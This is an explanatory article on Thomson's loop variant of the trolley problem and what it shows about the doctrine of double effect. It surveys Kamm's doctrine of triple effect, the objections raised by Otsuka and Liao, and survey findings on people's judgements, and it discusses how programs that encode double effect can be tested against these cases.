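# The Loop Variant of the Trolley Problem as a Test of Machine Double-Effect Reasoners

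## What is the loop case, and why was it devised?

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments about when a person may cause one death to prevent several. It began in 1967, when the British philosopher Philippa Foot wrote about the driver of a runaway tram. In the wording that Pourabdolrahim Seresht Ardebili quotes, the driver can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men at work on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot assumed that most people would let the driver steer towards the one man. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson published the loop case in 1985. Its side track curves back to rejoin the main track, so the five survive only if the trolley hits the man on the side track and stops there.

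Thomson devised the loop case as a counterexample to the idea that a rescue is wrong when it works by harming someone else. The best-known form of that idea is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even if it would be wrong as an intended means to that end. Computer scientists have since written programs that apply the doctrine, and programs that agree on the simpler trolley cases disagree on the loop case.

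### The switch and the footbridge

Foot asked why the driver may turn his tram when a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and give his organs to five dying patients. She answered that killing is worse than letting die. The surgeon must choose between killing one person and letting five die, whereas the driver will kill someone whichever way he steers, so he should kill one rather than five.

Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) gives the choice to a passer-by instead of the driver. In her version, the switch case, the driver sees five workmen ahead, finds that the brakes have failed, and faints. The passer-by is standing at a switch that can send the trolley down a spur to the right, where there is one workman. The valley sides are too steep for any of the workmen to get clear in time. If the passer-by does nothing, he kills nobody and merely lets five people die, so under Foot's rule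 he should not turn the trolley. Thomson thought that he may turn it, and if she was right, Foot's explanation fails.

The footbridge case is also a choice between five deaths and one. A trolley is about to pass under a footbridge and hit five workmen on the far side. Only a very heavy weight in its path will stop it, and the only one within reach is a fat man leaning over the railing. A small push would put him on the track. Everyone Thomson asked about this case said that pushing him would be wrong.

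### What double effect requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that an act of self-defence can have two effects, the saving of one's own life and the death of the attacker, of which the defender intends only the saving. The usual modern statement is Joseph Mangan's, from 1949. A person may do something that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

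1. **Nature of the act.** The act in itself is good or at least indifferent.
2. **Intention.** The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. **Means.** The bad effect is not what produces the good effect.
4. **Proportion.** There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

In the switch case, all four conditions hold. Turning a trolley is morally indifferent, the bystander is trying to save the five, and saving five lives at the loss of one is a grave enough reason. The man's death contributes nothing to the rescue, because the trolley leaves the main track whether or not anyone is on the spur, and the bystander could still hope that he escapes. On the footbridge the proportion is the same, but the man's body is what stops the trolley, so the means condition fails. The intention condition fails too, because someone who pushes a man in front of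 a trolley to stop it intends the trolley to hit him.

The two failures are distinct, though this is easy to miss because they occur together on the footbridge. The means condition concerns the causal order of events. In the New Catholic Encyclopedia's wording, which the Stanford entry also prints, the good effect must flow from the action at least as immediately as the bad one. The intention condition concerns what the agent is trying to do. A program can work out causal order from a description of the tracks and the people on them, but to work out an intention it also needs some account of the agent's goals or plan.

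It is also unclear what counts as the harm. Strictly speaking, the fat man's bulk stops the trolley, not his death, and the five would live even if he survived. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford entry reports no clear resolution of it. Anyone who formalises the doctrine has to decide what to count as the harm. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) describes a footbridge scenario, with two people in danger instead of five, in which the push "will damage the trolley and stop it; it will also kill" the man. Read literally, that makes his death a separate effect from the stopping. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), by the psychologists Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, instead describes battery to the man as the means, which makes the collision itself the harm. That choice is more useful for the loop case, where the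 collision stops the trolley.

### Thomson's extra bit of track

Thomson's stated target was a principle related to double effect, Kant's principle that one must never treat a person as a means only. The surgeon seems to use his victim, while the bystander does not. Thomson proposed a test for this distinction: an agent uses the one person only if the five could not be saved had that person vanished a moment before the agent acted. The surgeon meets this condition because he has no organs without the healthy visitor. The bystander does not, because if the workman on the spur vanished, the trolley would roll down an empty track and the five would still be safe. The test also groups the footbridge case with the surgeon, as one would hope, since without the fat man there is no weight to drop.

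Judith Jarvis Thomson's loop variant changes the track in the switch case so that the two lines circle back and meet instead of continuing to diverge. The five people on the straight track are thin, but together their bodies are thick enough to stop the trolley, so if it goes straight on, it kills all five and never reaches the one. The man on the right-hand track is fat enough to stop the trolley by himself, so if the bystander turns it, it kills him and never reaches the five. Thomson asks whether the bystander may turn the trolley.

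Her argument, with double effect put in the place of the Kantian principle, runs as follows:

1. In the switch case the bystander may turn the trolley.
2. The loop case adds only a further stretch of track, and that cannot make a major moral difference.
3. So in the loop case, too, the bystander may turn the trolley.
4. But in the loop case the rescue needs the man. If he vanished just before the bystander acted, the trolley would come round and kill the five.
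5. The collision is therefore a means to the rescue, and the doctrine forbids turning the trolley. It gives the wrong answer.

The substitution is small, but Thomson did not make it in her main text. She mentions double effect only in a footnote, where she writes that we should look at the means by which the agent both kills and saves, not at whether the killing or the death is itself the agent's means. Later writers drew out the consequence for the doctrine. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, treats the loop case as one of Thomson's grounds for abandoning double effect and points to a 1991 paper in which she gave more.

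Thomson's argument depends almost entirely on the premise that the extra track makes no major moral difference. She offers little support for it beyond the thought that "we cannot really suppose" otherwise, and she admits that some people feel more discomfort about turning the trolley in the loop than in the original case. A defender of double effect can answer that the extra track does matter. In the switch case, turning the trolley ends the danger to the five. In the loop case, as Otsuka observes, turning it does not by itself remove or even lessen the danger, since the trolley is still heading toward them by a longer route. On this view, the track changes what the rescue depends on, which seems to be exactly what the doctrine is about. Frances Kamm instead revised the doctrine into one of triple effect, which distinguishes acting in order to bring about a harm from acting because the harm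 will occur.

The premise that the bystander may turn the trolley in the switch case is also disputed. By 2008 Thomson had come to reject it, and *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, a journal article on her change of mind, reports that she no longer thought she had been right to reject Foot's solution. The argument still has force without this premise. If the extra track makes no moral difference, turning the trolley is permissible in both cases or in neither, so a doctrine that permits it in one and forbids it in the other must be wrong about one of them. The way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that double effect permits turning the trolley in the switch case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some who hold the doctrine in its absolute form do deny this.

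Thomson's second objection to explanations in terms of use was that an act can be wrong even when it uses no one. In a case of Foot's, a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. Thomson thought it clear that the hospital may not go ahead, even though the sixth patient's death plays no part in saving the five. So on her view, whether a harm is a means of saving people or only a side effect does not settle whether one may save them.

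She wanted to replace it with a rule about threats and rights. The bystander makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and does so by steps that do not themselves infringe anyone's rights. Sending a trolley down a side track wrongs nobody if it happens to miss the person there, whereas pushing a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. The rule therefore permits turning the trolley in both the switch case and the loop case and forbids the shove, which are the verdicts she was trying to explain.

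In Thomson's loop case, the five and the one shield each other from the trolley. If the five were absent, the trolley would run along the straight track, come round the loop and hit the one from behind, so he would die whatever the bystander did. Thomson asked whether a bystander who does nothing is therefore using the five to save the one, and answered that someone who does nothing uses nobody. Michael Costa argued in 1987 that the shielding partly explains why turning the trolley is permissible. To rule out this explanation, Otsuka stipulates that without the five the trolley would carry on harmlessly past the junction. This change matters for a formal model, because the one man's survival no longer depends on the trolley hitting the five.

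### The version in experiments and programs

Programmers have mostly worked from a different text, written by psychologists. In the scenario that Hauser and colleagues gave to website visitors, a man called Ned is on his daily walk near the tracks. A train is out of control, and five men crossing the line will not get off it in time. Ned can throw a switch that will "temporarily" turn the train onto a side track. On the side track is a heavy object, a man standing with his back turned. If the train hits him, it will slow down and the five will have time to escape.

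This is recognisably Thomson's case with a different mechanism. The man slows the train instead of stopping it, and the five then save themselves by getting off the track, which adds a link to the causal chain. The mutual shielding is gone. Readers are also no longer told outright that the side track leads back to the main one, and have to infer it from the word "temporarily" and a schematic drawing that, according to the methods section, accompanied the text.

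The loop case gave the psychologists a controlled comparison. In the companion scenario, a man called Oscar faces the same train and the same kind of switch, and a heavy object on the side track will again slow the train. In Ned's story that object is a man, but here it is a separate object with a man standing in front of it. Throwing the switch kills the man in both stories. In Oscar's, the death is a side effect, because the train would hit the object and the five would escape even if the man were not there. Hauser and colleagues designed the two stories to differ only in whether the harm is a means, and apart from some incidental wording they do.

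In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, Pereira and Saptawijaya adopted both scenarios for a program that predicts the consequences of possible choices and then applies a moral rule to them. They named Ned's case Loop Track, saying explicitly that the side track is a loop, and named Oscar's case Man-in-front. Their suite has six cases. Besides these two and the switch and footbridge cases, it includes two in which the agent never touches anyone. In Drop Man, a switch drops a man from a footbridge into the trolley's path, and his body stops the trolley. In Collapse Bridge, a switch brings down a whole footbridge with a man on it, and the bridge stops the trolley.

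### Telling rival rules apart

The switch and footbridge cases are poor tests of double-effect reasoning because other principles give the same verdicts. Hauser and colleagues pointed out that the common pair of verdicts, turn the trolley but do not push the man, fits at least three principles: double effect, the view that causing harm by direct physical contact is worse than causing it at a distance, and the view that introducing a new threat is worse than redirecting an existing one. A program with the single instruction "never push anyone" would get both cases right without representing means, ends or intentions.

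The table applies simplified versions of the three principles to the six cases. These verdicts follow from the rules as worded in the column headings, and no program produced them. The last column gives the verdict labels, which are the answers that Pereira and Saptawijaya treated as correct. They took these labels from the legal scholar John Mikhail's summary of human judgements.

| Case | Never push a person | Never create a new threat | Never use a harm as the means | Label |
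|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | permits | permits | permits | permissible |
| Footbridge | forbids | forbids | forbids | impermissible |
| Loop Track | permits | permits | forbids | impermissible |
| Man-in-front | permits | permits | permits | permissible |
| Drop Man | permits | forbids | forbids | impermissible |
| Collapse Bridge | permits | forbids | permits | permissible |

Loop Track is the only case in the table where the rule against using a harm as a means forbids the act while both rival rules permit it. Drop Man already identifies a program that only forbids pushing. But in Drop Man the agent puts a man in the way of a trolley that was never heading for him, so a program might forbid the act because it creates a new threat, without considering whether the harm is a means. In Loop Track the agent throws a switch to turn a trolley, as in the switch case, but the rescue depends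 on the trolley hitting a man, as in the footbridge case. A verdict of "impermissible" therefore cannot come from a rule against pushing or creating new threats. Man-in-front then checks that the program does not simply forbid sending trolleys down looping tracks with people on them.

All this assumes that somebody knows the right answer, which is questionable for the loop case. The table labels turning the trolley "impermissible". Yet according to Otsuka, most moral philosophers who have published on the case consider it permissible, and in the large international survey described in Daily Nous' *What Is Learned from 70,000 Responses to Trolley Scenarios?*, support for it averaged 72% across countries.

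## Does the person who turns the trolley intend that the man be hit?

Most philosophers who have written about the loop case would let the bystander turn the trolley. Double effect permits this only if the bystander does not intend the trolley to hit the man. Joseph Mangan's version of the doctrine also has a means condition, his third, which rules out producing the good effect by means of the bad one, whatever the agent intends. In the loop, the collision produces the rescue, so a philosopher who says the hit is unintended still has to drop or rewrite that condition. Frances Kamm, whose defence of this view later writers discuss most, rewrites the condition.

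### Why the hit looks intended

Pruss (2022), in *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa*, points out that if the side track were empty, turning the trolley would achieve nothing, because it would go round the loop and kill the five anyway. A bystander who understood the layout would leave the switch alone. If a large man were on the side track, the bystander would have a reason to throw the switch, and the only difference would be that the trolley would hit somebody. It is hard to see what he could intend other than that the man be hit.

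This reasoning relies on a principle that many philosophers take for granted, that a rational person who intends an end also intends the means he believes he needs. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010), a defence of the doctrine, uses a definition with much the same result, on which a person intends an effect if and only if it is his end or he believes it to be a state of affairs in the causal sequence that will result in his end. If the bystander's end is that the five survive, the sequence he expects is that the trolley turns onto the side track, hits the man and stops, and the five live. The collision is in that sequence, so by this definition he intends it. He intends it even if he regrets it, just as a surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient removes the leg on purpose, even if he is very sorry about it.

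The footbridge case also makes it harder to deny that the agent in the loop case intends the collision. Kahn (2024) presents the two cases side by side, and from the moment of impact they are the same: the trolley hits a man and stops, and five people live. Before that, the agent on the footbridge puts the man in the trolley's path, while the agent in the loop case turns the trolley toward him. That difference may matter morally, but it is not obvious how it could make the collision intended in one case and unintended in the other.

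Thomson concluded that the doctrine of double effect had to be abandoned. Kaufman (2016), in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Trolley Problem*, writes that moral philosophers widely regard the loop as a decisive refutation of the doctrine, although its defenders had long cited the trolley cases as evidence for it.

Someone who agrees that the hit is intended can also keep the doctrine, give up the intuition, and say that the bystander may not turn the trolley in the loop. They must then accept that an extra stretch of track can matter. Even Kamm, who would permit turning the trolley in the loop, thinks that additional track can change what one should do in some other cases (*Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, 2008).

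Another defence is that the loop is not a clean test. Michael Costa held that the turn is permissible partly because the five shield the one. If he was right, our judgement that the turn is permissible depends partly on something other than the difference between means and side effects, so it is weaker evidence about double effect. But this defence works only for Thomson's own layout. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, suggests the same change to the track as Otsuka, which removes the shielding. Anyone who still finds the turn permissible on the changed track needs an explanation other than Costa's.

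Warren Quinn's version of double effect allows the turn to be permissible even if the hit is intended. In what Quinn calls direct agency, the agent deliberately involves a victim in something because the victim's involvement will further the agent's purpose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Quinn holds that harm done this way needs more offsetting benefit than the same harm done indirectly, though he does not forbid it outright. Saving five people may be enough benefit to justify killing one. But pushing the man off the footbridge also kills one person to save five by direct agency, so a doctrine based only on these factors would have to permit the push as well.

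### "Because of" and "in order to"

Kamm's solution, in her book *Intricate Ethics* (2007), starts with an example about a party. In Liao's retelling, a host wants to give a party to have fun. It will leave a big mess, and she would not give it if she had to clean up alone, but she expects her guests to feel indebted to her and help. So she gives the party because they will feel indebted, in the sense that she would call it off if she thought they would not. She does not give it in order to make them feel indebted or in order to get her floor cleaned.

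Otsuka accepts this example, though he rejects what Kamm goes on to do with it. He reasons that one does not do something in order to mitigate the bad consequences of doing that very thing; if the host's aim had been a clean floor, she could have achieved it by not giving the party.

Kamm then describes the loop in the same terms. The trolley is heading for the five from the front, and the bystander's primary reason for turning it is to remove that threat. Turning it creates a new problem, since the trolley will now come round at the five from the other direction, and that would normally make the turn pointless. Hitting the man on the side track solves this problem by stopping the trolley. In Kamm's phrase, which Liao quotes, a bad effect of this kind "defeats the defeaters" of the primary reason. It gives the bystander a secondary reason to carry out the original plan. On Kamm's view, hitting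 the man is still not the bystander's goal, because the bystander turns the trolley because it will hit him, but not in order to hit him.

Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, says that the trolley hitting the man is a necessary causal means to saving the five in the loop, just as the hit is when someone topples a man off a bridge. But she rejects the principle that a rational agent must intend the means to his end. She thinks it fails when the means will come about as a side effect of something the agent has another reason to do. In that situation, he can take advantage of the means without having aimed at it.

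Kamm's wartime analogy may be more persuasive than the party. A bomber destroys a munitions plant, foreseeing that the explosion will kill some children nearby as a side effect. The mission would be pointless without their deaths, because their parents would quickly rebuild the factory if they were not grieving. Kamm holds that the bomber does not intend the deaths, even though he acts only on condition that they occur. It would be wrong of him to do anything more to bring them about.

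The doctrine of triple effect turns this into a rule. A review of *Intricate Ethics* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives Kamm's wording, on which a greater good may justify a lesser evil that the agent "must not intend but may have as a condition of action". The agent need not intend the greater good either, so long as he causes it and acts on the expectation that it will come about. By "evil" Kamm means here either an evil or an involvement that leads to one, so the rule covers both the collision and the death, and nobody has to decide which is the harm. Otsuka notes that Kamm does not endorse the doctrine without qualification and raises several problems for it herself.

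In the footbridge case, the rule gives the expected answer. Pushing the man affects the trolley only if it hits him, so someone who pushes him to save the five does so in order that the trolley hit him.

### One threat or two?

The analogy with the party works only if turning the trolley creates a new problem, the trolley's return, as the party creates the mess. Otsuka denies that it does, because turning the trolley does not by itself make the five any safer. There would be no mess without the party, but the same trolley would kill the same five people if the bystander left the switch alone. It would therefore be odd for the bystander to want to avoid a collision from the front for its own sake.

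Otsuka thinks Kamm's distinction does hold in a case of his own, Six Behind One. Six more people are behind the one man on the side track, and his body will stop the trolley from reaching them. The bystander wants to save the five on the main track. He would not turn the trolley if the man were missing, since it would then kill six people instead of five, so he turns it because it will hit the man. But the turn would save the five even if the man were not there, so Otsuka concludes that the bystander does not intend the hit. One might object that the bystander's goal is to minimize deaths, and that the hit serves this goal. Otsuka replies that the goal can be to save those five, within limits on what the bystander is prepared to do for them. If the bystander cared only about the number of deaths, he would not hesitate to kill the man on the bridge either.

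Liao reaches a similar conclusion by asking what the bystander wants. The host's goal of having fun is separate from the question of who cleans up. But Liao argues that it is implausible that the bystander's goal is to stop the trolley from hitting the five *from the front*. A collision from behind would be just as lethal and, depending on the tracks, might come sooner. On any sensible way of counting goals, the bystander wants the trolley not to hit the five, and the collision with the man is how he achieves this.

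Kamm tried to answer the worry about counting threats with a variant called Wagon. The diverted trolley stops harmlessly on the side track but presses a button that starts a wagon. The wagon heads round the loop towards the five and would kill them if it did not hit the one man first. Here the second threat is a different vehicle, and Kamm holds that the loop case is morally the same. Liao replies that if the two cases are alike, the second vehicle may not be a second threat in the relevant sense. Otsuka says that in both cases turning the trolley leaves the five in as much danger as before.

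By 2013 Kamm was putting the point differently. She says the five's being free of the trolley is the noncausal flip side of its moving away from them. The two are the same fact under different descriptions, so one does not cause the other. Apart from any new threats that the turn itself creates, the five are then free of every threat they faced independently of the bystander. Kamm calls this the "structural equivalent" of the greater good. The returning trolley would undermine it, and the collision protects it. On this account the hit sustains a good that is already partly in place, whereas in the footbridge case the hit has to produce all of it.

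Kamm's Tractor Case shows that the source of the second threat matters. A trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading towards five people. If the bystander turns the trolley, it will hit one man, and the collision will stop the tractor. The tractor was coming whatever the bystander did, so after he turns the trolley, the five still face a threat that he did not create. The hit therefore has to produce their safety rather than sustain it. Kamm suggests that turning the trolley may be permissible in the loop but impermissible here.

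Perhaps it is, but this is a claim about which harms are permissible, and it does not settle what the bystander intends. In both cases, something lethal is still heading toward the five after the turn, and only the collision will stop it. Someone trying to keep five people alive has no reason to care whether he started the second threat himself.

Kamm describes an agent whose plan would fit her analysis exactly. This bystander intends only to get the trolley away from the five on its present course. Normally he would reject this plan because the five would later die as a side effect, but he goes ahead because he foresees that the collision will prevent their deaths. He expects the five to live but does not intend to save them, so their survival is an unintended good, which Kamm's analysis allows to justify a harm. But Kamm adds that this reading of the loop may be unrealistic, and it is a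 strange state of mind for a rescuer. For an ordinary bystander, who turns the trolley because he wants the five to live, Otsuka and Liao seem to have the stronger argument.

Otsuka also challenges the doctrine with cases that lie between the loop and the footbridge. He borrows from Kamm a track that would carry the trolley in a circle back to where it started if one person's body did not stop it. He also uses Derek Parfit's case of an empty loop, where the diverted trolley presses a lever that drops someone from a bridge onto the track in front of it. According to Otsuka, Parfit reported that Kamm would permit the turn even then. Yet this is close to toppling a man off a bridge, which she forbids. John Martin Fischer makes the footbridge case more like the loop by sending the trolley up a ramp to hit a man on a bridge. Otsuka agrees with Fischer that it cannot matter morally whether a train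 goes to the right or upwards, and he very much doubts that anyone will find a principle that separates the bridge from the loops.

Kamm's reply to another critic, Alastair Norcross, suggests that her test is whether the act does anything about the original threat apart from causing the hit. In Norcross's case, someone speeds up a trolley, which makes it hit a person. Kamm says the extra speed is relevant to saving the five only because it causes this hit. She then alters the case so that the faster trolley jumps over the five and hits someone further on, whose body keeps it from looping back to them. Here, she says, speeding up the trolley has an independent point, even though the looping would defeat that point if the person were not there. The test separates these two cases well enough, but applying it to the plain loop brings back Otsuka's question of whether sending the trolley the long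 way round does anything for the five at all.

### Would he push the man back onto the track?

Impressions of whether the person intends the hit are suspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe which found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Its example is a man who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and into a workman. One may feel that he intended the death and that the bystander in the switch case did not, though the tracks are the same. A philosopher who already thinks that turning the trolley is permissible in the loop may judge the hit unintended for that reason. A test based on the agent's plan and behaviour would be better.

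By the simplest test, which is counterfactual, a person intends an effect if he would not perform the act unless it had that effect. The bystander would not turn the trolley onto an empty loop, so by this test he intends the hit. Kamm rejects the test because it also implies that the host intends her guests to feel indebted. Critics of Kamm such as Otsuka have reason to reject it too, since he does not think that the bystander in Six Behind One intends the hit, even though that bystander would not act if the man were absent.

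Kamm turns instead to the American philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes the part that intentions play in planning. As Liao sets out her version, someone who intends to bring about a result will show three marks:

1. He looks for means of bringing it about.
2. He pursues it, so that if one way fails he adopts another.
3. If he is rational, he filters out intentions that conflict with it.

On Kamm's account, the bystander shows none of them. He notices that what he must do to turn the trolley away will also cause it to hit the man, without his doing anything more. He does not look for ways to make it hit the man.

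The second mark is easiest to see when something goes wrong. Suppose the man steps off the side track just after the bystander throws the switch. If the bystander had intended the collision, one would expect him to push the man back, or at least to be ready to. In Kamm's own example, the diverted trolley will jump over the man and continue around to the five unless the bystander gives it an extra push, which it does not need to clear the main track. In another version, the trolley would drag the man along, and a harder push would bring them both to a halt. Kamm says the bystander should not give the push, because its only point would be to make the trolley hit the man. She argues that since he need not be prepared to give it, he need not have intended the hit when he turned the trolley.

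For the third mark, Kamm imagines a bystander who turns the trolley and then runs to pull the man off the track. If the rescue fails, the trolley hits the man and the five survive. If it succeeds, the five are no worse off than if the bystander had never touched the switch, and they had some chance of being saved. Intending to rescue the man is inconsistent with intending that he be hit, so this bystander does not intend that he be hit. This fits her later lecture, where she holds that an impartial bystander who cannot move the five may and should help a man out of a trolley's path, even if only the man's body protects them.

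Kamm accepts that the bystander *does* intend the hit if he has a chance to save the man and does not take it. So two people could throw the same switch, and only one of them would intend the hit. Thomson does not say whether the bystander would shout a warning.

Liao argues that the first two marks, as Kamm uses them, are too strict. Suppose a man's mortal enemy asks him at a party to pass a tray of nuts. The man happens to know, though his enemy does not, that it contains nuts to which the enemy is fatally allergic. The man had no plan to kill anyone and had not looked for a way to do it. He passes the tray, as good manners require, and the enemy dies. Surely he intended to kill him, even if he would have let the matter drop had his enemy turned down the nuts. So a person can intend a result without having searched for means to it and without being ready to try again.

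The same goes for the man who steps off the track. A bystander who refuses to push him back may never have intended the collision, or may think that pushing people in front of trolleys is wrong. Someone who pockets a banknote he finds on a café table intends to have the money, even if his scruples would stop him from picking a pocket to get it.

The attempted rescue is better evidence for Kamm, since someone who is really trying to pull a man clear of a trolley can hardly be trying to have it hit him. Kamm reports that Otsuka conceded in correspondence that the rescue test could still be used against Otsuka's view. Otsuka had also dropped an argument based on a different case, Five Loop. He thought the agent in Five Loop intended the hit, but a parallel variant of Six Behind One convinced him that this did not settle what the agent intends in the original loop.

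Yet if the rescue test shows that the bystander does not intend to hit the man, as Kamm needs, it also makes it doubtful that he still intends to save the five. If he succeeds in rescuing the man, the trolley kills them. By the third mark, a rational person who intended to save the five would rule out a plan to remove the only thing that can stop the trolley. He might say, coherently, that he only meant to give them a chance, but he would then be much less committed to the five than the bystander in Thomson's story seems to be.

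### Taking advantage of a harm

Even if Kamm is right that the bystander acts because of the hit without intending it, it would still need to be shown that this is morally better than intending it. Liao doubts that it is, and gives the example of someone who wants to spend an evening with a friend at an expensive restaurant. He would not arrange the dinner if he expected to pay, but his friend is extremely rich and will be so pleased to be asked that he will insist on paying. He arranges the dinner primarily so that they can have a good time together, not *in order to* get his friend to pay. Still, he seems to be manipulating his friend, and it would have been more respectful to be open about the arrangement.

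Kamm argued that her party-giver does not treat the guests as available for her purposes. The guests would leave her worse off by making a mess, so when they clean up they merely remove a threat they presented. Liao replies that friends do not aim merely to leave each other no worse off. Kamm's argument also fits the loop badly, because the man on the side track has not created any threat. The bystander sends the trolley round, and the man is simply in a useful place.

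Kamm also points to the bystander's unwillingness to give the extra push as a sign that he does not regard the man as there to be used. Liao responds by changing the dinner example. The host now resolves to take the bill when it comes, to say nothing about its size, and at first to refuse any offer to pay. He runs a real risk of having to pay, but Liao thinks he still treats his friend as a walking chequebook. The loop case is worse, because the friend at least gets an evening out, while the man on the track gets nothing. Liao allows that if the bystander was committed all along to attempting a rescue, this at best mitigates the offence.

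*Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* follows Kamm in distinguishing an effect that a person intends from one that motivates him to act. It argues that whether an act is permissible depends at least partly on how the act forms the agent's character, and it uses contrived cases like these only as illustrations. This gives the distinction some support that does not depend on such cases. That support does not by itself establish Kamm's view of the loop, because under the paper's definition of intention, the bystander intends the hit if he believes it is a step towards his end.

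### Thomson's change of mind

Thomson's original argument started from the premise that a bystander may turn the trolley in the switch case, but she withdrew that premise in "Turning the Trolley" (2008). She imagined a bystander who can let five people die, turn the trolley onto one workman, or turn it onto himself. Thomson held that he may not sacrifice the workman to save the five when he could sacrifice himself instead. He is not required to give up his life, though doing so would be admirable, but if he will not, he must let the five die. In the ordinary switch case he cannot turn the trolley on himself, but Kamm quotes Thomson as denying that he can even then "decently regard himself as entitled" to impose on the workman a sacrifice that he would refuse to make. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, she concluded that if turning the trolley is impermissible, the trolley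 problem is a "nonproblem".

She added an argument that does not depend on what the bystander would sacrifice. Even if he would gladly die for the five, the workman might not, and nothing obliges the workman to agree.

Kamm replied with a case in which a bystander puts a protective shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and hit someone else. Kamm thinks the bystander may do this even if the person hit has not consented, and even if the bystander would not, and need not, put up a shield that sent the trolley towards himself. Thomson would have to find some further difference between the shield and the switch.

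Thomson's reversal also bears on how much weight to give the intuition that turning the trolley is permissible in the loop. She had to explain why so many people, including her earlier self, had approved of the bystander's turning the trolley. She suggested that our abhorrence of a killing depends on how drastic an assault it requires. Pushing a man off a bridge is drastic, but the bystander at the switch merely turns a trolley. The act in the loop is equally mild, so this explanation would apply there too, and it would give a defender of double effect a reason to discount our tolerance of the act. Kamm is unconvinced. She imagines a bystander who turns a second, harmless trolley into the first one to knock it off course, killing somebody on the way. He too merely turns a trolley, but she doubts that people would approve. She offers no survey to support this prediction.

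Philosophers had used the loop case for two decades to argue that double effect is too strict. Without the premise about the switch, the case no longer supports that conclusion. The doctrine may instead be too lenient, mistakenly permitting the turn in the switch case.

But the argument can use a driver instead of a bystander. Thomson still held in 2008 that the driver of a runaway trolley may turn it from five people towards one, and in fact must, because otherwise he will kill the five and not merely let them die. Kamm objects that this reasoning would also let the driver topple a man from a bridge if that were his only way to stop the trolley. Most people will agree that the driver may turn the trolley, even if they don't accept Thomson's reason. If the side track loops back towards the five, and the extra track makes no moral difference, he may turn the trolley there too. As in the bystander's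 case, only the one man's body will then stop it.

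## What do people judge when they are given the case?

Thomson's argument depends on the turn being permissible in the loop case, but Pereira and Saptawijaya, following John Mikhail's summary of human judgements, label it impermissible. Psychologists have put versions of the loop to tens of thousands of people. In the large online samples, most people would turn the trolley, though fewer than in the switch case. Psychologists disagree about whether much of this difference is due to the man being used as a means.

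### Ned and Oscar

Hauser and colleagues collected answers on a public website between September 2003 and January 2004. Each visitor read four stories on separate pages and said whether the act in each was morally permissible. For the main comparisons, they used only each visitor's first story, so that no answer could depend on an earlier case.

Of the people who read about Ned, whose train will slow down only because it hits a man, 56% said he may throw the switch (95% confidence interval 53 to 59%). Of those who read about Oscar, whose train will hit a heavy object with a man standing in front of it, 72% said he may (69 to 74%). The two groups totaled 2,612 people, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

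Oscar's story is a better control for the loop than the switch case is. In the loop, the trolley still threatens the five after it turns, and if the man's body fails to stop it, six people die instead of five. Someone who approves of the turn in the switch case but not in the loop might be reacting to that risk, or to the odd track, rather than to the man's role in the rescue. Oscar's train takes the same sort of detour as Ned's and also needs something to slow it down.

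The gap between Ned and Oscar is 16 percentage points. On the same website, 89% of respondents judged it permissible for a passenger called Denise to turn a train in the switch case, and 11% said the same of a man called Frank shoving someone off the footbridge, a gap of 78 points. Cohen's *w*, an effect size for which 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.5 large, is 0.17 for the first gap and 0.78 for the second.

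Hauser and colleagues report figures for both Oscar and Denise but do not compare them. Both kill one person as a side effect of diverting a train, yet Oscar's approval is 17 points lower than Denise's. The stories were not designed as a pair, and they differ in other ways (Denise is on board the train while Oscar is out for a walk, and her side track does not loop back). Still, differences that should not matter under double effect lower Oscar's approval by about as much as using the victim as a means lowers Ned's.

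The gap appeared in every subgroup large enough to test. It was 19 points among both Catholics and people with no religion. It was 25 points among people with some exposure to moral philosophy and 13 among everyone else, although a separate test, which counted the individuals who judged the two stories differently, found no significant difference between those two groups. The level of approval was less consistent across subgroups. Among women, 61% approved of Ned's action, compared with 49% of men and 48% of people in their twenties.

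Only 5.8% of people who read both stories in one session judged them differently, presumably because the near-identical texts made them want to be consistent. The psychologists then wrote to people who had seen just one of the stories and sent them the other, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, a third permitted Oscar's act and forbade Ned's. The share among people in general would be lower, because the psychologists had written only to those whose first answer already fitted this pattern.

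Hauser and colleagues also asked these people to explain their judgments. After excluding blank replies and replies that added assumptions to the story, they had 23 explanations, only three of which gave a factual difference between the cases as the reason. They conclude that people apply double effect without being able to state it. That may be so, but then the evidence for the principle is almost entirely the 16-point gap, which depends on the wording of two stories.

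### The man as a heavy object

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, ran the comparison again and found no gap. They recruited people in public places in New York City and Boston and had each person rate the moral acceptability of one case on a nine-point scale. The average rating was about 5.9 both among the 152 people who read the loop case and among the 74 who read a version in which a heavy weight behind the victim stops the trolley.

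Greene and colleagues attribute the difference to Hauser's wording, which calls the man on the side track a heavy object in Ned's story but not in Oscar's. They trace a similar gap, reported by John Mikhail in 2000, to the same phrase. Their explanation comes from a 2007 paper by Waldmann and Dieterich, whose findings agree with those of Greene and colleagues.

The complaint is plausible but can be read in two ways. Calling a man a heavy object may simply be unpleasant, in which case the gap is not evidence about double effect. Or the phrase may help readers notice that Ned is using him as a heavy object, in which case they are responding to the right feature. A story that stressed the man's causal role in neutral words would help to separate these possibilities.

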